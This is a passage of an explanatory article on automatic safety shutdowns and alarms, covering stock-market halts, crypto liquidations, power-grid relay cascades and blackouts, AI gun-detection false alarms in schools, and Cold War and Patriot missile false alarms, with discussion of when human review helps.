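It did find a problem in the link between shares and futures. Before three of the halts, the E-Mini had hit its overnight limit of 5 percent, so its price could not show how far investors expected shares to fall. In October 2020, CME widened the limit to 7 percent. It also began to reopen futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares, to give share traders a current futures price to use as a guide.

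### Halts and forced sales since 2020

The SEC made the market-wide rule permanent in 2022. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by 6 percent, one percentage point short of the threshold for a halt. That day provides only limited evidence on whether the threshold strongly draws prices toward it, because the lowest prices came near the end of the day, and a 7 percent fall doesn't stop trading after 3:25 p.m.

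On 5 August 2024, the South Korean exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8 percent. The index closed 8.8 percent down and rose 3.3 percent the next day. Tokyo has price limits on individual shares but no market-wide halt in share trading. Its Nikkei index fell 12.4 percent the same day and rose 10.2 percent the next. The Korean halt may have prevented a similar overreaction, but Japan also faced a sudden rise in the yen, which hurts its exporters.

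The rules for price bands are still not settled. In 2024, the exchanges proposed putting nearly all exchange-traded products into the group with the tighter bands, according to a filing with the SEC.

The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* describes an arrangement in which only selected products get the tighter price bands. The bands also apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The lack of coverage outside those hours matters more as trading hours grow longer, and in 2024 the SEC approved an exchange that plans to trade for 23 hours a day.

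Cryptocurrency exchanges rely on forced liquidation, an automatic response that adds to selling rather than interrupting it as a halt does. They lend customers money to make larger bets and sell a customer's position when losses have nearly used up the customer's own stake. Someone who bets $10,000 with $1,000 of their own loses the full $1,000 if the price falls by 10 percent, so the exchange sells a little earlier. The sale pushes the price down and can trigger the liquidation of another customer's position.

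On 10 October 2025, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. CoinGlass, a data company, counted about $19 billion of forced liquidations within 24 hours, the most it had recorded. The true total was probably higher, because some exchanges publish only part of their liquidations.

Bad data made matters worse, as in August 2015. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token called USDe that is supposed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents, while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at the price on its own market, so it liquidated some customers' positions. It later paid about $283 million to compensate users affected by this and similar price gaps.

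Some exchanges ran short of buyers and closed profitable bets on the other side to balance their books. If a trader had offset a bet on a rise on one exchange with a bet on a fall on another, the closure of one bet could leave the trader exposed on the other. A halt on a single exchange could have trapped the same trader, since prices would have kept moving elsewhere. The exchanges had no shared rule for halting trading together.

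### Comparing a halt with no halt

A market that has just fallen 7 percent in a few minutes will often be calmer 15 minutes later, whether or not the exchange halts trading. Because halts begin at extreme moments, comparing the minutes before and after makes them look more effective than they are. A crash that continues after a halt also doesn't prove that the halt was useless, because the fall might have been worse without it.

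Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, came closer to a proper comparison. They looked at the single-share pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash, and compared price moves that triggered a pause with similar moves that didn't. The pauses broke price trends and helped traders work out a new price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

The exchanges claim more for market-wide halts than the record supports. A halt gives people time, which they can use if they have reliable prices and linked markets stop and restart together. In August 2015, both conditions were often missing. The record can't show how much of the recovery in May 2010 was due to the five-second pause, or whether 7 percent is a better threshold than 6 or 8.

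Exchanges could test single-share bands, which halt trading often enough for an experiment, by varying the width of the band slightly at random. They could then compare shares that just triggered a halt with shares that made the same move but didn't trigger one. Traders would no longer know the exact threshold, which might weaken any magnet effect or simply make them sell earlier. Market-wide halts are so rare that the same experiment would take many decades.

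## Automatic shutdowns in power grids and transport

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment, so a grid can't pause for 15 minutes as a stock exchange can. Automatic devices therefore disconnect lines, power stations and customers within seconds or less, without anyone's approval. These disconnections nearly always prevent damage with little disruption. In a few large failures, however, each device protected its own equipment but the grid as a whole lost power.

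### How a relay works

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a piece of equipment and opens a switch called a circuit breaker when the readings look dangerous. If a tree touches a high-voltage line, a large current flows to the ground and can wreck equipment. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) says that relays can disconnect such a line in less than a tenth of a second. That is too fast for a person to read an alert and approve the disconnection, so an engineer decides in advance by choosing the relay's setting.

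The most common relay on transmission lines calculates impedance, which is voltage divided by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance drops sharply. Each relay covers three zones.

| Zone | Length of line covered | Delay before disconnecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nearest 80 percent of the line | None |
| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | Slight |
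| 3 | Well beyond the end of the line, as a backup if other equipment fails | One to two seconds |

Zone 3 has to respond to a smaller drop in impedance to detect distant faults, and a heavy overload can cause a drop of that size. If the impedance is 1 when a line carries its full rated current at normal voltage, a short circuit that halves the voltage and multiplies the current by five lowers it to 0.1. An overload of 20 percent with the voltage 9 percent too low lowers it to about 0.76. A relay that acts below 0.8 would therefore disconnect this healthy line, while one that acts below 0.5 would leave it connected.

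A false alarm by a relay is a needless disconnection, and a miss is a fault that goes on damaging equipment. The harm from a false alarm changes from hour to hour. When other lines have spare capacity, they take over the power and customers notice nothing, but when those lines are nearly full, the extra power can push them past their own thresholds. The relay's setting stays the same in both cases because the relay measures only its own line.

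Power stations have a similar problem. The Task Force found generators that disconnected when the voltage fell to 90 percent of normal or even sooner, although motors keep running until it falls to about 70 percent. It recommended that generators stay connected until the voltage falls to 80 percent or lower. An owner who sets the limit at 90 percent protects the generator, but the grid loses its output just when power is short.

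The last defence is automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz (Hz) in North America or 50 Hz in Europe. American rules at the time of the 2003 blackout required equipment that could cut 25 to 30 percent of demand in steps, generally starting at 59.3 Hz. The last step had to come before the frequency reached 57.5 Hz, when generators disconnect to prevent damage. Load shedding works only if the generators stay connected until those customers have been cut off.

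### 14 August 2003: the slow phase

The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. It began in northern Ohio, in the network of the utility FirstEnergy.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 15:05 | A main line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44 percent of its rated load |
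| 15:32 | A second main line does the same, at 88 percent |
| 15:41 | A third does the same, at 93 percent |
| 15:42 | Control room staff realise that their alarms have failed |
| 15:39 to 16:05 | Smaller lines overload, sag and disconnect |
| 16:05:57 | A relay disconnects the Sammis–Star line, which has no fault |
| 16:10:36 to 16:13 | Thousands of automatic disconnections black out much of the north-east |

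For almost an hour and a half, FirstEnergy's operators assumed nothing was wrong because they received no alarms. Two computer servers also failed, and the computer staff received automatic alerts. The staff restarted one server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but didn't check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen. A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the call as wrong or irrelevant and didn't investigate why the report conflicted with what the control room's equipment showed.

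The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57. The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to cut demand when voltage fell, and its operators didn't try to cut it by hand. They had an hour in which they could have acted, but for most of it they didn't believe there was an emergency. Once they did, they had 24 minutes left, and each further line failure increased the cut needed.

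### 14 August 2003: the fast phase

The Sammis–Star line was carrying about 120 percent of its rated current at about 91 percent of normal voltage, the overload in the example above. Its zone 3 relay detected this as a distant short circuit and disconnected the line, as it was set to do. In the next five minutes, another 13 important lines disconnected in the same way. Some of their relays were nominally zone 2, but engineers had set them to reach as far as zone 3.

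The Task Force concluded that these relays greatly widened and sped up the blackout, though they did not cause it. Without them, each overloaded line might have lasted another 20 or 30 minutes before it heated up, sagged and touched something. One smaller line had carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal load for 20 minutes. The investigators thought operators might have gained between 15 minutes and an hour to recognise the problem and cut demand. No model can show how long the lines would have lasted, or whether operators who had missed their chance in the first hour would have made good use of more time.

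From 16:10:36, human action could no longer help. The disconnections in Ohio and Michigan left power only one route to Detroit and Cleveland, and 3,700 MW surged through Ontario. Relays in New York and Pennsylvania disconnected more lines, and the north-east split into "islands", each of which had to balance its own supply and demand.

Load shedding then cut off more than 10,600 MW in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario, but most of each area still lost power. More than 500 generators shut down during the blackout. About 80 of them shut down before the grid split into islands, and many others disconnected during load shedding because their owners had not coordinated their protection settings with the load-shedding scheme. Most of New England kept power because its supply and demand happened to be close to balance when it separated.

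Disconnection also stopped the blackout from spreading south and west once the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The investigators looked for a way a region could have deliberately separated itself before the surge arrived, but found none, because separating can itself destabilise a grid and no measurement that day would have given the signal in time.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability rules, ran its own inquiry. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) places responsibility on the people and organisations that had failed to look after the alarm software and the trees, rather than on the software or a tree. This fits the slow phase well but explains less about the fast phase, in which relays worked as intended and their combined effect was the problem.

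Congress made reliability rules enforceable in 2005, as the investigators had urged. A later NERC standard addresses the zone 3 problem. In its basic form, it bars a relay from disconnecting a line carrying up to 150 percent of its emergency rating, even with the voltage down to 85 percent. In the units used above, the relay may act only below about 0.57 (0.85 / 1.5). Sammis–Star's 0.76 would have been well above that limit, although the unusual mix of power on the line that afternoon makes the comparison rough. NERC also ordered FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 MW within ten minutes.

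### Trains that would not restart

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England. *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage*, by the British energy regulator Ofgem, attributes the power cut that followed to the combined loss of two large generators (the Hornsea One wind farm and the gas-fired station at Little Barford) and a number of small local ones. Protection systems at many of the small generators responded to the disturbance as if the generators had been cut off from the grid, and disconnected them.

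The losses came to almost 1,900 MW, while the system operator was holding about 1,000 MW in reserve. When the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, automatic load shedding cut off about a million customers, roughly 5 percent of demand. This was a successful response to a sudden shortage. The frequency recovered within minutes, and everyone had power again after about 40 minutes, according to *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a summary by the consultancy TNEI.

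It was a disaster for the railway around London, even though hardly any track lost power. Two types of electric train built by Siemens, Class 700 and Class 717, had software that shut down their drive equipment when the frequency of the supply fell to 49.0 Hz. ORR, the rail regulator, found that it acted within 200 milliseconds and locked out 29 trains. Drivers restarted seven of them, but 22 had to wait for a technician to arrive. Two more trains were stuck behind them, and staff had to evacuate passengers from 30 trains. (Counts differ. RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset* reports that 60 units shut down, according to the train operator.)

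The Register (2020) reports that 371 trains were cancelled, 220 partly cancelled and 873 delayed, or about 50 disrupted services for every train that locked out. It also quotes the regulator's finding that the designers seem not to have given weight to the disruption a lock-out would cause. In the cost formula, they considered M, the damage a bad supply might do to the train, but left out most of F. A permanent lock-out is sensible after a fault inside the train, because restarting could cause a fire. But a dip in the national grid is over by the time anyone wants to restart the train, and Siemens accepted that it should not have caused a permanent lock-out.

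Recovery also caused problems on the electricity side. Power Technology reports that the owners of the two large generators agreed to pay £4.5 million each because their plants had not stayed connected. UK Power Networks, which runs local networks in and around London, paid £1.5 million because it had started to reconnect customers before the system operator told it to. In a more fragile grid, reconnecting demand too early could have pulled the frequency down again.

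Load shedding had also cut off Newcastle airport, which has since obtained an exemption. Such exemptions are reasonable individually, but each slightly reduces the demand the scheme can disconnect unless the network operator adds other customers. The industry also sped up a programme to change the protection settings at thousands of small generators so that fewer would disconnect in the next disturbance.

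### Data centres that leave together

In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia made the voltage dip, and equipment at data centres switched them to their own backup power. From the owners' point of view the protection had worked, but the grid, which was otherwise working normally, lost about 1,500 MW of demand at once. According to the American Public Power Association, the grid's operators had not anticipated this.

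Two automatic systems, each sensible on its own, combined to cause most of the loss. Most faults on power lines are temporary, so a circuit breaker that has opened usually closes again automatically. If the fault is still there, the breaker reopens, and each attempt causes another dip in voltage. The data centres' equipment counted these dips and, Power Magazine reports, typically disconnected after three within a minute, a design that Bauer (2025) calls "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. The magazine also reports that about 1,260 MW disconnected on the third dip.

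The grid now had more power than it needed, so the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 107 percent of normal and came down when operators switched off equipment that had been supporting it. The data centres stayed on backup power for hours because staff had to reconnect them by hand. This was slow, but it may have been safer than an automatic return, since 1,260 MW of demand coming back in the same second would have disturbed the grid again.

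The risk of a sudden large loss of demand depends more on whether data centres have identical settings than on how many there are. If ten data centres use 150 MW each, and each disconnects needlessly in one voltage dip out of ten, the average loss is 150 MW per dip. When their responses are independent, a dip will practically never disconnect all ten. When they have the same settings and experience the same dip, one dip in ten disconnects them all and the rest disconnect none. The average loss is still 150 MW, but the grid operator has to be ready to lose 1,500 MW at once. An owner who tests one site would find the same error rate in both cases.

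A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and on 22 July 2026 the region's grid operator, PJM, had its largest yet, which Power Magazine puts at 3,000 MW. PJM's staff reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after a fault that the grid had cleared normally.

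Regulators have been slower to act on these settings than on relays, partly because the equipment belongs to customers. NERC's *Incident Review* warned about simultaneous losses of this kind after the 2024 event, and NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) describes similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines. In March 2025, Bauer still listed whether large customers should have to register with NERC as an open question. NERC then asked grid companies to explain by 28 January 2026 how they study and connect such customers, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. In its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), NERC says it "must act now" on the risks from large computing sites.

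### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout of Spain and Portugal began with too much voltage, which no earlier European blackout had done. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the inquiry by a panel of 49 experts, which the association of European grid operators set up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence to the second:

- At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada.
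- At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces.
- At 12:33:19, the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe.
- At 12:33:21, the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

The first three losses add up to about 2,000 MW, or 8 percent of the 25,638 MW that Spain was using according to Digital Substation. Each disconnection then led to more. A generator disconnected because the voltage at its connection was too high. It had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the electricity that sustains electric and magnetic fields. Too much reactive power raises the voltage, so without the generator the voltage rose further and the next generator reached its own threshold for disconnecting.

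Load shedding started in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse. The original problem was high voltage, but load shedding responds to low frequency, which by then was resulting from the loss of generators. Cutting off customers may have raised the voltage further, because lightly loaded lines push it up. The panel wants the automatic defences to account for rapid changes in voltage.

Protection settings were again part of the cause. The panel found that those at many plants either broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little room between a permitted voltage and one at which generators disconnected. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional power stations, which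 were supposed to help control the voltage, did less than required.

One important defence still depended on people, who were too slow to use it fully. Operators in Spain control the voltage partly by manually switching shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Earlier that day, power had begun to swing back and forth across Europe. The operators calmed the swings, but this raised the voltage, and they had disconnected some reactors while the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

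The panel names a combination of causes and was not asked to decide who was liable. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British research centre UKERC, rejects the common claim that too much renewable energy was to blame. This is consistent with the panel's findings, since wind and solar plants can control voltage if the rules require it. In June 2025, Spain's regulator approved new rules that allow them to do so. Overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia soon after the Iberian one, according to an official inquiry reported by Balkan Green Energy News in April 2026.

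### Texas, February 2021

In Texas in February 2021, people saved the grid by cutting off customers before the automatic equipment did. Early on 15 February, in extreme cold, power stations were failing faster than the state's grid operator, ERCOT, could replace their output. According to the joint inquiry by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, ERCOT ordered the first cuts at about 1:20 a.m. and had ordered 10,500 MW of cuts within roughly 40 minutes.

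The frequency fell to 59.302 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which automatic load shedding would have begun. It stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many generators could have disconnected to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have collapsed.

These two thresholds left a dangerous gap. At 59.35 Hz, the generators' clocks would have been running but automatic load shedding would not have started, so the frequency could have stayed there for nine minutes without any automatic cut to demand. The operators prevented this by ordering cuts themselves. They could do so because they could see the frequency, had clear authority to order cuts, and could rely on the utilities to carry them out. FirstEnergy's operators could also see the frequency in 2003, but they could learn little from it about the lines they were losing, and the alarms for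 those lines had failed. The Texas grid also failed slowly enough for people to respond, with half an hour between the first order and the lowest frequency.

The cuts were necessary, but they left more than 4.5 million people without power. They reached 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days. At least 210 people died, most of them for reasons connected with the outages. Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody would be without power for long, but many could not, because they had to cut so much demand and other circuits were reserved for hospitals or automatic load shedding. Some cuts also stopped equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse. Regulators later required power stations to prepare for cold weather and told utilities to keep the circuits for manual and automatic cuts separate as far as possible.

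### Would a human override have helped?

It would be natural to blame these cascades on the lack of a human override. The events give that explanation limited support.

| Event | Time for people to act before the fast phase | What people did | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About an hour | Didn't cut demand, for lack of working alarms | Up to four days in parts of the United States |
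| Great Britain, 2019 | Seconds | Nothing they could do in time | 40 minutes for customers, much longer for trains |
| Texas, 2021 | About half an hour | Cut demand and prevented a collapse | Nearly three days |
| Northern Virginia, 2024 | About a minute | Rebalanced the grid afterwards | Hours for the data centres |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Over an hour of unsteady voltage, then seconds | Calmed the swings, but switched reactors too slowly | About 12 to 17 hours |

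An override has no value during a fast phase because nobody can use it. Even a person who could veto each relay would have to judge correctly which disconnections were needless, and a wrong veto could destroy a transformer that takes months to replace. In 2003, people had authority during the slow phase but lacked information. In Spain, faster automatic switching of the reactors would have been more useful than more human control.

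Automatic equipment can still act before people have time to, as the zone 3 relays did in Ohio. The remedy there was to make the relays less sensitive while still letting them act without human approval. A longer delay has a similar effect but allows more damage when the fault is real. Neither change works unless someone compares the settings for lines, generators and customers, and the Task Force found in 2003 that nobody had done this.

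Operators may also have the authority to cut off a city to prevent a blackout but be afraid to use it, because they could never prove that the blackout would have happened. The Task Force therefore recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut demand according to approved guidelines. It also found that the companies involved had no shared understanding of whether the grid was in an emergency, and asked for clear definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions.

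The case for human control is much stronger after a shutdown. The British trains come close to a controlled comparison, because the same dip in frequency stopped trains of the same types. Drivers restarted seven, while 22 waited for technicians. Those 22 were running newer software that no longer let drivers clear a permanent lock-out by restarting the train from its battery.

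## Case reports: people who confirmed, cancelled or overrode an alarm

The British train drivers were dealing with a shutdown that had already happened. Investigators of other incidents have recorded how people cancelled or confirmed an alarm, or overrode a machine that was already acting on one. These people worked in schools, air defence, a nuclear power station and airliners, and had between half a minute and two hours to decide.

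### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Maryland, was waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The school's cameras run gun detection software made by the Virginia company Omnilert, and the software misidentified what he was holding as a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

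| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software raises the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The reviewers took at most two minutes and were right, but police still arrived about 17 minutes after the cancellation. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Allen told a local television station that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

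Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how the principal had missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Someone zooming in on a student's hand on a phone screen can easily overlook a second text message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

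The district sends alerts to administrators such as the principal "for awareness purposes" and leaves the decision to its central safety office. But a principal who gets a picture of what may be a gunman outside the school will probably want to act. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department, and one of the three reviewers was also from the police. So people in the department knew the alert was false a quarter of an hour before its officers drew their guns. The officers were responding to a "suspicious person with a weapon", which suggests that the phone calls had left out that the report came from software. WMAR also reports the inspector general's warning that the district loses control over alerts once the police are involved.

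Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, says Omnilert's own staff review the alerts. According to Education Week (2025), schools can choose to check the alerts themselves instead, as Baltimore County does.

Its reviewers seem to prevent many unnecessary police visits. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. Sending officers to every alert would mean at least 100 visits for each one needed. Even some of the needed visits turn up nothing. *Incident 1267* in the AI Incident Database reports that officers searched Parkville High School, in the same county, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon.

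Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects racial bias. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which looks for objects and takes no account of race. That design doesn't rule out bias, because face recognition software isn't told anyone's race either, and its false match rates still differ widely between groups. To settle the question, someone would have to compare false alarm rates for students with different skin colours. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software can answer.

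In November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. No court has yet tested their allegations. In *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos*, Branch (2025) blames the decision to try unproven surveillance tools in schools at all. The timeline partly supports this argument, because without the software there would have been no alert to mishandle. But it also shows that the human check worked and the failure came afterwards.

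### A confirmed clarinet in Oviedo

On 9 December 2025, a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, walked down a corridor in camouflage and a tactical vest, holding his clarinet at his shoulder like a rifle. It was a Christmas dress-up day, and he had come as a soldier from a film. ZeroEyes, another company that searches camera footage for guns, sent an alert. The school went into lockdown, which it calls "Code Red", and police arrived within minutes.

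Accounts differ on whether a person was involved before the lockdown. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025), an AI-written summary, says the system triggered it automatically. The principal's letter to parents, reprinted in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), could mean the same, since it says the student's behaviour "triggered the Code Red to activate". But ZeroEyes said that trained employees review every alert before it goes out, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). Its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, defended this alert as a sound judgement. An analyst therefore almost certainly looked at the picture and confirmed the false alarm. A member of staff may then have called the Code Red, or the confirmed alert may have started it without anyone at the school deciding.

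While an officer was searching classrooms, dispatchers told him that on closer review the suspected rifle might be a band instrument. He went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found the boy with the clarinet.

Alaimo denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to send the police than not. He said school officials want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". This reasoning gives M, the harm from a missed threat, a very high value in the cost formula. If a missed gunman is 10,000 times as bad as a needless lockdown, acting is justified at any chance above 0.01 percent. Many parents would accept that ratio.

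Critics dispute both the ratio and the value of the review. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, which trains school staff, warned of "alarm fatigue" and of the danger when armed police enter a school expecting a shooter. The Kenwood arrest shows that F can be much larger than the harm of a few minutes behind a locked door. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that reviewers who are told that a computer has seen a gun, and that seconds may be critical, will tend to call the object a weapon. Experiments on automation bias are consistent with his argument. Alaimo also expects reviewers to confirm doubtful cases, but he and Marlow disagree about whether that is a fault.

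The more readily analysts confirm alarms, the less a school gains from their review. *Audiovisual Gun Detection with Automated Lockdown and PA Announcing IoT System* (2026), which presents a rival design, puts the delay before a ZeroEyes notification at up to 25 to 30 seconds. That delay is reasonable if analysts stop most false alarms, but harder to justify if they confirm anything resembling a gun.

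Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a weapons detector it was helping to train because the detector kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

Officials at both Kenwood and Oviedo said afterwards that the system had worked as intended. They were right in the sense that a low threshold is bound to produce alerts like these. But if a false alarm counts as correct operation, even a large number of them can't show that the threshold is too low.

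### The gun that raised no alert

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student walked into the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and fired ten shots within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The district had installed Omnilert's software in all its schools a year earlier, but the software raised no alert.

The explanations don't quite agree. According to ABC 17 News, district officials said that the gunman was too far from the cameras, while the company's chief executive said that the gun wasn't visible. In a later statement, reported in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the company said that there were cameras at the location, but that the gunman did not brandish the gun in view of any that were "running visual gun detection". The company has since advised schools to enable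 detection on all eligible cameras. This suggests that the software wasn't analysing every camera in the building, a problem that adjusting the threshold could not have fixed.

A student who survived has sued Omnilert. WPLN News quotes the company's reply that its system "did not malfunction in any way". That may be true of the software, but the system still missed the gun because of the camera coverage, which left the people in the cafeteria no safer than a software fault would have. The system later recognised guns correctly and raised an alarm, but they were carried by police and school officers who had come to help, according to a local report quoted in Techdirt's *Gun Detection Tech Fails To Detect Gun, Prevent School Shooting*.

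A human reviewer can't correct a miss of this kind, because there is nothing on the screen to review. Even a working alert would have come too late if the first sign of the gun was the first shot, because a notification 25 seconds later would have arrived after the last shot. A camera helps only if the gun is in view for some time before the shooting begins. Fran Bush, a former school board member, thought that ordinary metal detectors, which the school didn't have, would probably have found the gun. Undark also reports that there is little or no empirical evidence that AI weapon detection has prevented a shooting in a school or similar place.

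### Lockdowns without review

Some schools have removed the human reviewer. The Sheridan School District in Englewood, Colorado, installed gunshot sensors in 2020. When they detect a gunshot, the system locks the doors, plays a recorded warning and alerts the police. This takes about three seconds, according to *A Colorado School District Listens for Lockdowns*, an admiring case study from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In High Point, North Carolina, a similar system requests a police dispatch "without requiring human intervention", according to Police Magazine.

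Automatic action is easier to defend for gunshots than for images of possible guns, because a shot means the harm may already have begun and each second of review is more dangerous. If the ten shots at Antioch were evenly spaced, about eight came after the first three seconds. Locked classroom doors would not have protected anyone in the cafeteria, but they might have protected people in the classrooms if the gunman had moved on.

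At Greenwood High School in Arkansas, a sensor in the toilets raised a false alarm when it registered a slammed door as a gunshot. The school's toilet sensors mainly detect vaping but also monitor for gunshots. The school locked down and police came, 5NEWS reports. Sheridan's sensors may be less prone to this error. Police Magazine says the model used in High Point, from the same product line, combines sound with infrared, and a slammed door gives off no flash.

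A mistake in Sheridan would do more harm, however. The system treats the whole district as one building, so a shot near one sensor starts a lockdown at every site in three seconds. Nobody on site can end it quickly. Students learn to open the door only to the police, who carry special key cards, so a false alarm at one school would confine the district's 1,160 or so students until officers had reached each building. The district's chief operations officer called the shared lockdown a "glitch" that he expected to be resolved.

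Camera software can also lock specific doors, according to Omnilert's *School Security Systems*, which tells customers that some districts prefer an immediate lockdown and others a silent alert to administrators and police. *Lockdown Procedures and AI*, a guide from a competing vendor, recommends that an authorised reviewer check live video before anyone starts a lockdown.

The prototype in *Audiovisual Gun Detection*, built at Eastern Michigan University, locks classroom doors without human confirmation. Its image software classified 94.6 percent of test pictures correctly. If its error rate were the same for pictures with and without guns, and it checked one picture a second, it would misjudge about 1,360 harmless pictures from a single camera in a seven-hour school day. The design therefore passes on only pictures about which the software is highly confident, and a second AI model, from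 OpenAI, checks them. This second model replaces the human reviewer, so the system's safety depends on how often it also misjudges the pictures that the image software got wrong.

### Missile attacks that people disbelieved

The best-known cases of people rejecting a false alarm come from the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers directly checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real launches, found that none had, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

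In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip put false missile counts into the messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. The counts kept changing and differed between command posts, which made officers suspect a fault. The sensors showed no launches.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Much of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, in which he also admitted that he had been far from sure.

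In each case, people had information that the alarm didn't contain. The Americans had other sensors, and Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like. They also had some minutes to use this information, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

The American commanders took precautions while they checked whether the alarms were real. In 1979, fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines. These steps saved time in case the attack was real, and commanders could reverse them if it wasn't. But the Soviets might have noticed them and mistaken them for preparations to attack, and Soviet precautions would then have alarmed the Americans further.

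These cases are good evidence that people can catch a false alarm when they have an independent source. They are also often cited as proof that a person should make the final decision, but we can't tell from them whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack. There has never been one, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have just as good a record as Petrov.

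### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on board.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for such missiles were so broad that an aircraft coming down to land fit them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, probably wasn't working. The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so it couldn't easily check its information against other units'. The crew had the authority to refuse to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and no independent information on which to base a refusal. Their training had covered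 generic threats rather than the weapons Iraq was likely to use or the signs of a false alarm.

No more than two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot's warning system indicated that he was a target, and he fired at the radar, damaging it but hurting no one. One false alarm had triggered another, and the pilot, like those who shot down the Tornado, acted on a warning from his equipment.

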